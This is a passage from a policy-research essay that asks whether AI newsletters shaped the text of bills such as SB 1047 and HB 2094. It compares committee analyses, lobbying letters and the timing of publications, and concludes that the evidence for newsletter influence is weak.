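Committee analyses are the best place to look for newsletters in the legislative record, because that is where staff explain why a bill should change. The Assembly privacy committee's June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 cites no newsletter, though it does use other informal sources. Its estimate of how much computing power existing models had used comes from an investment fund's blog post, and its figures for GPT-4's training data come from a tweet.

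The Assembly committee's staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce to explain two of their biggest amendments, which removed the limited duty exemption and rewrote the shutdown clause. CalChamber (2024) listed Ronak Daylami, a former chief consultant to the same committee, as its contact on the bill. She would have known what committee staff look for in a letter, though her career move is ordinary in Sacramento and doesn't suggest anything improper.

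A group could be quoted at length and still not get what it wanted. In April, Senate staff rejected CalChamber's catch-22 argument about the exemption. Assembly staff later accepted nearly the same argument, but their solution was to abolish the exemption, leaving every covered developer with the full set of duties.

A year later, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced the new bill's approach to the expert group Newsom had appointed.

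No published testimony or interview seems to show a legislator or staff member crediting a newsletter with a clause in any of the six bills. This is only weak evidence that newsletters had no influence. A staff member who learned of a problem from Hyperdimensional might still cite CalChamber, because a registered opponent's letter is a more respectable source than a Substack post. A passing mention would also be easy to miss in the many hours of legislative hearings.

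### Why timing proves little

The evidence for influence varies a good deal in strength:

| Evidence | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A citation | R Street's letter to Youngkin | Shows that the essay reached his office, not that anyone acted on it |
| A change that matches a proposal | The 25% limit on fine-tuning, which Mowshowitz had suggested | A quarter is a round number |
| A participant's own account | Ball on his research for the AI Action Plan | He was describing his own importance |
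| An observer's opinion | Labenz on the revisions to SB 1047 | Gives no examples |
| Timing alone | The Future of Privacy Forum's withdrawal, twelve days after Ball's essay | Thierer had confronted the forum weeks earlier |

The best evidence that a source influenced a bill's text is a change that matches the source, especially in an unusual detail. Virginia's bill shared wording with the EU's AI Act, which was evidence of this kind. An odd phrase or a mistake copied from a newsletter would also be persuasive, and the 25% limit is the closest anyone has come to finding one.

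Timing is much weaker evidence because newsletters appear so often. Ball published 75 essays in about 16 months, or one every six and a half days. At that pace, nearly all of SB 1047's ten amended versions would have come out within a week or so of a new essay, whatever had caused the amendments. Most of the essays weren't about SB 1047, but anyone looking for a connection afterwards could pick the ones that were.

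Companies and trade groups were making the same arguments. Ball's complaint about startups came before the $100 million threshold, but Wiener had also met with founders by then, and they could make their case to him in person.

Newsom's veto message is an even better example. It argued that smaller models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. CalChamber's coalition had made that argument in the spring, when it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that smaller models "can present much greater risks" than large ones, though Alexander wrote that he wasn't sure "a single person in the world" believed it. In June the coalition told the Assembly that the bill regulated AI technology instead of "high-risk applications," another of Newsom's main points. Staff printed both complaints in their analyses, which the governor's office could easily have read. This doesn't prove that Newsom got his reasons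 from CalChamber, but anyone who credits a newsletter would have to explain why CalChamber wasn't the source.

Brookings wrote that potential misrepresentations of SB 1047 had influenced its final amendment. The claims Brookings examined came from investors and academics as well as commentators, so even if it was right, newsletters may have had little to do with the amendment.

Dated drafts and emails would settle many of these questions. A draft of the June 5 fine-tuning clause that noted who suggested 25% would show whether Wiener's office took the number from Mowshowitz. A staff memo to Youngkin on HB 2094 would show whether anyone had followed R Street's footnote to Ball's essay.

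Such records are hard to get. California's open-records law for the legislature generally exempts preliminary drafts and letters to individual members, and Virginia lets its governor withhold working papers. OSTP is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act but can usually withhold drafts and internal advice. An interview might be quicker, since Wiener's legislative director could probably remember where the 25% came from.
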